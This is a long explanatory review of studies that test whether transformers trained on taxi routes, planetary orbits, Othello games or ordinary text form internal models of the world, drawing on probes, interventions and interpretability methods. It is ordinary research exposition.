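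Language training didn't help with Othello either. With 20,000 random games, six of Yuan and Søgaard's seven models did worse if they had first trained on text. Words may simply be poor preparation for lists of squares, but the result is not evidence that the models had acquired a general ability to track a board. As a more direct next step, Li and colleagues suggested looking for similar representations in language models whose training text happens to include records of games.

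## A model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan

Like an Othello board, a street map is a small world that a program can check exactly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns:

```
from 820 to 1412:  N  N  NW  E  SE  end
```

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. The models got no coordinates, distances or street names, only a token for each intersection and for each of eight compass directions. The team made three training sets:

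- 2.9 million shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides;
- 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic;
- 91 million random walks, which wander through the city until they stop.

All three models did well on the usual tests. Their next turn was almost always legal, meaning a street led that way. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

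### Compression and distinction

Legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

A town with three intersections and one-way streets shows what the team measured instead:

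```
P --E--> Q --E--> R --W--> P
```

*Compression* tests whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. Starting from P, the routes "E" and "E E W" both end at Q, so the same continuations should be possible after each. A model fails this test if it allows "E W" after the first route but not after the second.

*Distinction* tests whether a model tells different places apart. The route "E" ends at Q and "E E W" ends at P. The only legal next move from either place is E, so a test of single moves can't separate them. A test of two moves can, because "E E" is legal from P but not from Q. *Recall* is the share of such distinguishing continuations (counting only the shortest) that the model also treats as distinguishing. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

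In the real test, two routes count as reaching the same state only if they also have the same destination. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. For compression, the team sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other, and a single rejected move was enough to fail the pair. These are the scores, along with those for the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained:

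| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished places almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. The compression test is very strict. If 30 continuations average 80 moves each, they contain 2,400 moves, and a model that wrongly rejects one move in 1,000 would pass only about 9% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.79 and its distinction score barely fell. The two shortest-path models did badly on distinction at every threshold.

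### The impossible map and the detours

The team had each model produce 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections to see what map the outputs implied. Their program drew real streets wherever a route allowed. When a turn was illegal, it added the false street that made the most later turns legal. The random-walk model's map contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers.

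A control experiment indicates that a few random slips would not produce such a map. The team took correct routes and mislabelled a turn in as many of them as the model had got wrong, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This rules out randomly scattered errors as the explanation, but the model could still have a good map and sometimes lose track of its position. The control doesn't reproduce that kind of error, because the route after a mislabelled turn still continues from the right intersection, whereas a model that has lost track of its position may give turns that suit a different part of the city.

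Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. When 1% of turns were replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%, and when 10% were replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with half its turns replaced at random. With three quarters replaced, 74% of its routes were valid, or 51% if each replacement was the legal turn the model had ranked lowest.

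In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said the AI was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn" and had no real conception of Manhattan.

The Othello models differed even more. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the model trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the one trained on synthetic games. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random play includes the bad moves that champions avoid. The synthetic set was also far larger, so the Othello results alone don't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. The taxi models separate the two better, because the noisy-shortest-path model went through its data five times and processed more tokens in total than the random-walk model, but did much worse.

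The team also gave seating puzzles to eight language models. Each puzzle had three people and three seats, and a state was the set of arrangements that the clues still allowed. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged a new clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The eight models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

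### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection v, they averaged the hidden states at that intersection and subtracted the overall average:

u_v = c_v − c̄

This gives each intersection a direction in the space of hidden states. They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current hidden state. At layer 18, this worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

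That alone was not very surprising, since Vafa's probe had already found the right intersection 99% of the time. The new evidence came from interventions. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move west of its goal, and T is one move south of the goal. The team edited the hidden state h at layer 11 to move the taxi from X to T:

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the model uses this representation, it should now go north instead of east. In 200 such cases, it chose the move that leads from T to the goal 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the team used random intersections.

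To test whether the model also represents streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The direction that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict where each legal move would lead, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

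In a smaller model, results on the insertion test got worse late in training while probe results kept improving. The team therefore treats success on the insertion test as good evidence that the model has learned a street, but failure as weak evidence that it hasn't. So the 76.6% may underestimate how much of the street network the model has learned.

The model keeps track of the taxi using its own earlier position estimates. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing those estimates lowered the accuracy of the decoded position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the record of which moves the taxi had made lowered it only to 99.0%. The model is therefore updating a position as it goes, not recalculating it from the full list of moves.

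The model also has what the team calls a *goal compass*, a pair of directions in the hidden states that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel roughly that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the team removed the compass, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away on only 23% of rides, down from 94%. A test of legal moves alone would therefore not show whether the model can navigate to a distant destination.

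### Why a good map produces illegal turns

The model has 4,516 intersection directions but only 1,600 numbers in each hidden state, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90.

Suppose the taxi is at A, and the direction for another intersection, B, is 48 degrees away. If the hidden state contains A's direction with strength s, plus some noise, then

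score for A = s + noise_A
score for B = 0.67s + noise_B

because the cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67. B wins if its noise exceeds A's by more than 0.33s. With a strength of 500, that takes a difference of 165. With a strength of 250, a difference of 83 is enough, and the model then favours turns that are legal at B.

If the model mistakes intersection A for intersection B, the error often does no immediate harm, because a turn that is legal at B is often legal at A too. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The model can then use its earlier positions to correct the mistake.

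The position signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its goal. This rarely happened in training, where rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 on the routes Vafa and colleagues used for their map. Situations with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go accounted for 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. Detours lead to the same situation because they keep pushing the taxi away from its goal. A single forced turn disrupted the signal no more than a turn the model had chosen.

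If this explanation is right, strengthening the position signal should restore legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every move:

| Test | Original model | With the position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours (lowest-ranked legal turns) | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

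This cut the number of rides with illegal turns by about two thirds. Results on the other two tests improved less, so weak position signals explain only part of those failures, unless the edit was imperfect.

The compression test also measured something different from what its logic suggests. The team inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came in the continuations. When the team kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

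This finding also fits results from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), in which Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a smaller but equally deep transformer on the same random walks six times over. The model scored 0.65 on compression when they limited the test to destinations at most 50 moves away, and 0.52 when Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test on it.

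### Models with a much weaker map

Beckmann and colleagues found little evidence of a usable map in the models trained on shortest paths. Their method reliably decoded only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version. The probes for streets were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. The method is partly responsible for these low scores, since a trained probe could read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model 92% of the time. But the trained probe's directions worked even less well for moving the taxi, so the model apparently makes little use of them. Both models have a working goal compass, which may be most of what a short, direct route requires.

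Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on grids of 16 places that were renamed for every sequence. A model trained on random walks computed its position by layer 8 and did not need the earlier directions in later layers. Models trained to find shortest paths depended on those directions in every layer. The random-walk model also predicted next steps on larger grids with 98% accuracy, whereas one shortest-path model found only 3.6% of the straight routes across them.

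The training objective also matters. Teoh and colleagues trained a model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next turn. This raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with random detours from 85% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improved results on the shortest-path data.

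### A map that fails on unusual routes

Vafa and colleagues inferred that the model had an incoherent map because its outputs, taken together, were incoherent. For the random-walk model, that inference was wrong, or at least much too strong. Someone can have an accurate street map and still give bad directions after losing their place on it. Inferring a coherent map from good directions is no safer, because the shortest-path model gave excellent directions but showed little sign of a usable map.

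A sceptic can reply that a map is meant for handling unusual routes, and that a driver who knows the city can cope with a detour however long the journey has already been. The repair located the fault, but it depended on researchers who knew the taxi's position and kept supplying it, which the model can't do for itself. Vafa and colleagues also defined success by behaviour from the start. Under their definition, a model recovers the map only if it allows exactly the legal routes, and the random-walk model still fails that test.

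The disagreement is partly about what counts as a world model. If the term covers the rules for updating a position as well as the map, the random-walk model has a faithful map but an update process that becomes unreliable on long journeys. Given the interventions, "no conception of Manhattan" is too strong a description, though the detours show that the world model is incomplete.

The map is weaker evidence of abstraction than of representation. The random walks contain 4.7 billion tokens, so each street appears about 480,000 times on average. The model could have learned every connection separately, as Othello-GPT seems to have learned separate rules for different parts of the board. But combining those connections into new routes requires more than recalling whole rides.

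Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training on long, distant rides would reduce the errors. One could restrict that extra training to the southern half of Manhattan. If long rides in the north also improved, the model would have learned a general way of tracking its position. If they did not, the sceptic's view that it learns the city piece by piece would look much stronger.

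## A model trained on planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain the ellipse and applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at a distance r, attract each other with a force

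F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The same law helps explain the path of a cannonball and the tides. For predicting a planet's next position, the ellipse and the force law work about equally well, so good predictions don't show which one a model has learned. As Keyon Vafa put it in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

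Vafa, who had led the taxi study, worked with Chang and other colleagues on *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a study of whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote the bodies' positions at regular intervals as one long sequence. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token.

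A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 20 billion of these tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

### Five laws of gravity

The team then fine-tuned the model to output forces instead of positions. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

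In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and at two points in each of 1,000 others. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, on its predictions for the rest of those 1,000 systems. Five random samples of predictions gave five formulas:

```
Newton:    F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Sample 1:  F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)
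Sample 2:  F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
Sample 3:  F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
Sample 4:  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
Sample 5:  F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))
```

As a control, the team used a simple method that estimated each force from the two most similar known cases, given the true masses, positions and velocities. From these estimates, the same search found Newton's law all five times. So the data were sufficient, and the search worked when the predictions were good.

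Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That seems too strong. The same fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from one test set, so the model couldn't have applied a different law to each. More likely, its predictions fitted no simple formula, and the search found a different chance pattern in each sample. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, for example, the second formula is nearly constant, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass. But the predictions clearly didn't follow Newton's law, which is the more important result.

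### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. For a more general test, the team developed the *inductive bias probe*, which measures how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Despite its name, it isn't a classifier applied to hidden states.

Their simplest example is a line of positions, which Vafa compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out each move: right (R), left (L) or stay (S). The sequences "R R L" and "S R" both leave it on pad 2. A model that has learned to predict these calls then goes through the following test:

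1. The researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each pad, for example 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples, each labelled with the 0 or 1 assigned to the pad where the frog ends up.
3. They record the copy's outputs for new sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels.

If the model's inductive bias is towards the true state, two sequences that end on the same pad should get the same output every time. Sequences that end on different pads should often get different outputs. The two scores are based on

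respecting state = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | same state]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | different states],

where m_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D. The team rescaled both so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one. A model that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but fails to distinguish anything, so both scores are necessary. They resemble the compression and distinction tests from the taxi study, except that they measure how a model learns a new task.

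Models did well with two or three pads and worse as the number grew. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. Four recurrent or state-space architectures scored higher on both measures.

For orbits, the team used outputs that were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, also did badly. In an easier test that gave it two known forces from every system, its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is incorrect but does have the force weaken with distance.

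### Othello boards with the same legal moves

On Othello, where the state is the board, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. To find out what it was tracking instead, the team compared pairs of different boards. The score for distinguishing two boards was 0.63 when they allowed different next moves and 0.46 when they allowed the same ones. The other four architectures showed the same pattern, so the models seem to group boards partly by their legal moves. When the team fine-tuned a model to output whole boards, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

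This is compatible with the finding that linear probes can read the board from Othello models. A model's hidden states can contain the whole board even if fine-tuning mostly uses the features that mattered for predicting the next move.

The probe may also miss some of what a model has learned. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the trained one. But after both models were fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs, the trained model was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. So training on games gave the model something useful about the board that the probe, with its random labels, didn't detect.

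Vafa and colleagues report that probe scores correlate with success on this task and two similar ones, but they don't say whether the correlations are positive or negative. The published scores give negative correlations under the formula in the main text, largely because an untrained recurrent network has by far the highest probe ratio and does very badly on the tasks. A different formula in the appendix gives positive correlations. The evidence that the probe predicts success on new tasks is therefore weak.

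### Tokens, noise and a short context window

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing force law to how Vafa's team set up the model. They first object to the 7,000 bins. A planet at x = 1.000 AU falls in bin 3,570, and one at 1.015 AU falls in bin 3,571. These positions are neighbours in space, but the model starts with unrelated random numbers for the two tokens and has to learn that they are close.

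Using the trained model that Vafa's team had released, they found that a linear probe could recover a coordinate from the vector for its token with an R² of only about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Errors that large would keep the model from accurately computing a force that depends on distance, but its predictions are so accurate that it must recover positions much more precisely somewhere in its layers. The researchers concede that it might store the map in a nonlinear form.

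In experiments on simple waves, they found that the unexplained share of the variation, 1 − R², followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the data therefore cuts the unexplained share by a factor of 2.2, and halving the number of bins cuts it by 2.5.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa's team got worse predictions with them. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the model built on its own predictions, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the model better at handling such errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

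But the model still did not represent forces precisely. That required a third change, to the *context length*, which is the number of past positions the model can use. Under Newton's law, a planet's last two positions are almost enough to determine the next one:

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + aΔt²

Here Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration, which points towards the sun and has size GM/r² for a sun of mass M. Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2, and the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) on a circular orbit. Without gravity, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity changes the first coordinate by −0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimals.

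A model with many past positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The researchers used linear probes to look for both the force and the shape and orientation of the ellipse. These are the approximate R² values for the best layer:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the short-context model resembled Newton's approach, and the long-context model resembled Kepler's. The long-context model also made better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

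The force result is less impressive than 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the equation above gives

a ≈ (r_next − 2r_now + r_before) / Δt².

If a hidden state contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can get both components of the acceleration by adding and subtracting them. The model need not represent force separately, let alone a law. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues made no interventions and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the original model had failed.

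### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its hidden states. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Information about speed and distance had become harder to read from the layers that changed most.

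Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, because every star had exactly one solar mass. This is a fair objection to the test on our own solar system, but it doesn't explain the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and the formula that Internò and colleagues derived from its readings contained an extra term besides 1/r². Still, their result suggests that the original design didn't prevent the model from representing force approximately.

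Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins but gave the model help with physics during training. In one version, the model also had to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This lowered the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although results without this help varied widely between training runs.

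The models still predicted forces poorly. After they were fine-tuned on 25 known forces per orbit, the cosine between predicted and true force directions averaged 0.34 for the plain model and 0.54 for the best of nine versions. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, even though the true force always points at the star. That version used positions relative to the star and an extra objective about how hidden states change over time. A different version gave the best forecasts under ordinary conditions, so better forecasts didn't necessarily come with better force predictions.

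### Who supplies the inductive bias

The reply by Liu and colleagues supports part of the claim that world models emerge from prediction. The data don't explicitly include the shape of an orbit, but the long-context model came to represent it because that helped with prediction. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a separate essay by Liu, argues that world models are not unique, since people can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations. On this view, the transformer may have a world model even though it failed to find forces.

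But the designers supplied much of what led the model to forces. Smooth coordinates and tolerance of noise are useful assumptions in many fields, but a context of two positions is much more specific. It works because forces determine acceleration, which is a large part of what Newton discovered. Someone who didn't already know this would have had no reason to choose two, because longer contexts gave better predictions. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier project that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

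More varied training data might also help a model learn Newton's law. Liu points out that fitting curves works for simple orbits but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. Representing forces would therefore improve predictions more for a model trained on many kinds of motion. In the regression experiments, transformers switched from recalling stored functions to using a general method when training included enough different functions. None of these orbit studies trained one model on such a mixture of motions. They show that predicting orbits alone is a poor way to learn Newton's law, but they don't rule out learning it through prediction.

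### Language models that already know the law

Newton's law appears many times in the training text of large language models, so they don't need to discover it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) would recognise when to use it. For each of five simulated solar systems, the prompt contained 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the other 440 strengths, which were labelled only as "outcomes" and not as forces.

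Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude, so none of the formulas included distance. Within one system, the masses are constant and the force varies only with distance. A model could therefore produce formulas like these by roughly repeating the average of the ten known values, without having found any law.

The test was small, and the formulas are based on only five systems. The task was also harder than applying a known law, because the models first had to guess what the numbers measured. A prompt that identified the numbers as forces would show whether the models failed to recognise the problem or failed to do the calculation.

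## Places, dates and unwritten steps in full-size language models

The Othello, taxi and orbit models each learned one small world from sequences researchers had prepared. Full-size language models learn from ordinary text. Some facts about the things named in that text are easy to check, such as where a town is or when a person died.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examines whether Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, holds information about places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names, ran each name through a model with no other text, and saved the hidden state at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict either a latitude and longitude or a date from that hidden state.

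The first two columns show how well the probes did on new names. The last two columns are for the 70-billion-parameter model. They give the percentage of other items that the probe placed closer to an item's true position than it placed the item itself, so 50% is chance. For "held out", the team removed a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year from the probe's training data.

| What the probe predicted | R², 7B | R², 70B | Ranking error | Held out |
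|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7% | 16% |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 12% | 19% |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 26% | 43% |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 | 12% | 12% |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 11% | 12% |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 18% | 20% |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. New York was the exception, probably because few people write about its individual schools and bridges.

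Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from the probe's training data because a probe can predict coordinates that the model doesn't represent. Suppose the hidden states record only which country a place is in. A probe could give "in Kenya" a weight of 0, "in France" a weight of 47 and "in Norway" a weight of 64, and its latitudes would be roughly right, although it learned the geography entirely from its training labels. It could not locate a country missing from that training data. In the actual test, the probe tended to put unseen countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the features itself, and point out that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

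They also looked for signs that the model uses this information. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values and had the model complete "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. Switching off one "space neuron" worsened predictions about climate types the most, and switching off another worsened predictions in sentences such as "the highest mountain in Europe". These results cover a few hand-picked neurons and the worst-affected sentences. They show that the model uses something related to dates and places, but the team did not change the model's internal location for a town to see whether its answers changed to match.

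### Maps from word counts

Researchers had recovered maps of this kind from text before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in 2009 that simple word statistics contain the rough relative positions of cities, and in 2012 Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Gurnee and Tegmark considered the correlations in this work fairly weak and its samples small, at a few hundred well-known cities.

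Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the comparison on their own data with *static word vectors*. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. For a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors, so no network processed the name at all. A second version used one vector for each Wikipedia article, which distinguishes places and people who share a name. These are the results for names that have such an article vector:

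| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

So word associations alone account for a large part of the result. The article vectors have an advantage because each one is already matched to the right place or person, while Llama-2 has to identify it from the name. Even so, Llama-2 is about three times as precise on places.

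Barenholtz argues that most of this extra accuracy comes from sorting places into the right country. Giving every place the average position of its country would yield an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. A model can therefore reach an R² of 0.9 with little more information than which country each place is in. The vocabulary of text about a country is enough to sort places this way. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities.

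Llama-2 does encode some geography within countries, though. When Barenholtz removed everything in its hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Barenholtz did not analyse Gurnee and Tegmark's American places. Those are all in one country, so sorting by country can't explain the probes' scores of 0.80 to 0.86, but sorting by state might explain much of their success.

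A harder test left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Probes on every representation then did worse than always guessing the average position of the missing places. This is evidence against a single flat map that a probe can extend in any direction, but a curved map could fail in the same way, since a straight line fitted to one part of a curve often fits the rest poorly.

### Why word counts contain a calendar

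A curved map is what Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive from word counts. Let P_ij be how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j how often each appears overall. A measure of how strongly the two words attract each other is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

which is 0 if they appear together only as often as chance predicts. Common methods for making word vectors choose them so that the product of two vectors, w_i·w_j, is close to M_ij.

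The key observation is that, for many words about time and place, M depends almost entirely on distance. Take the four seasons and suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Vectors with exactly these products are

```
spring  ( 1,  0)
summer  ( 0,  1)
autumn  (-1,  0)
winter  ( 0, -1)
```

These are four points on a circle, in calendar order, although the calculation used only word counts. The same calculation also gives a circle for months, and a curved line with two ends for years. Both shapes appear in word vectors and in the hidden states of large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, release dates form a curve and American places form a surface.

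Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the circle remained. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The months' co-occurrences with a large part of the vocabulary therefore also reflect their order.

### Whether statistical origins count against a representation

Everything a model learns from text, including any arithmetic, comes from the statistics of the text, just as Othello-GPT's board came from the statistics of move lists. A sceptic's objection that the map is "only statistics" therefore doesn't disqualify it as a representation, since the same objection would rule out any representation an experiment could find in a trained network.

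The match with the world also isn't accidental, even though it originates in word counts. Seasons shape how often different months appear together in text, because people write about things like skiing when there is snow. In the model of Karkada and colleagues, the time of year is a hidden cause of the word counts, and the vectors recover it. This is a modest version of Sutskever's claim that text is a projection of the world.

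The objection does show that a readable map isn't enough to conclude that a model has gone beyond word associations. Barenholtz makes only this narrower claim and leaves open whether language models have internal models of the world. Some evidence suggests that models learn more than associations. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used speech addressed to children to study how models learn to connect a word with the thing it names. Co-occurrence explained the early progress, but later improvements diverged from it.

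The more important difference is whether the information affects predictions, as it must in a world representation. A table of word vectors contains a calendar but makes no predictions from it. A good test for maps would be to shift a model's hidden state for Dallas to the coordinates of Seattle and ask the model which ocean is nearest. Researchers at Anthropic have run an experiment of this kind on the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

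### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt was:

```
Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is
```

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, continues the prompt with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also go straight from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often appear in the same texts. The output is the same either way, and "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

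*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) breaks the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and traces which features strengthen which others. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to strengthen features that favour the word "Austin".

They then suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, without changing the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the association between Dallas and Austin, this replacement should not have produced California's capital. They also traced a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine retrieval with an intermediate step to reach its original answer, Austin.

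### Words a model is ready to say

The Dallas case is one prompt. A much larger study from Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for unwritten steps in general. (This is the Gurnee of the Llama-2 maps.) Its starting point was that a model may be ready to say a word without being about to say it. The team found the corresponding patterns as follows:

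1. They measured how a tiny change to the hidden state h at one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones.
2. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and leaves the general tendency to bring up a word.
3. They multiplied a hidden state by J and applied W, the model's usual output step, to get a score for every token:

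scores = W · norm(J h)

The highest-scoring words are those the model is ready to output. The team calls this method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for such a matrix. Each word has its own direction v in the hidden states, and the *J-space* consists of combinations of a few of these directions, typically up to 25.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps, and the lens ranked 21 highest first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

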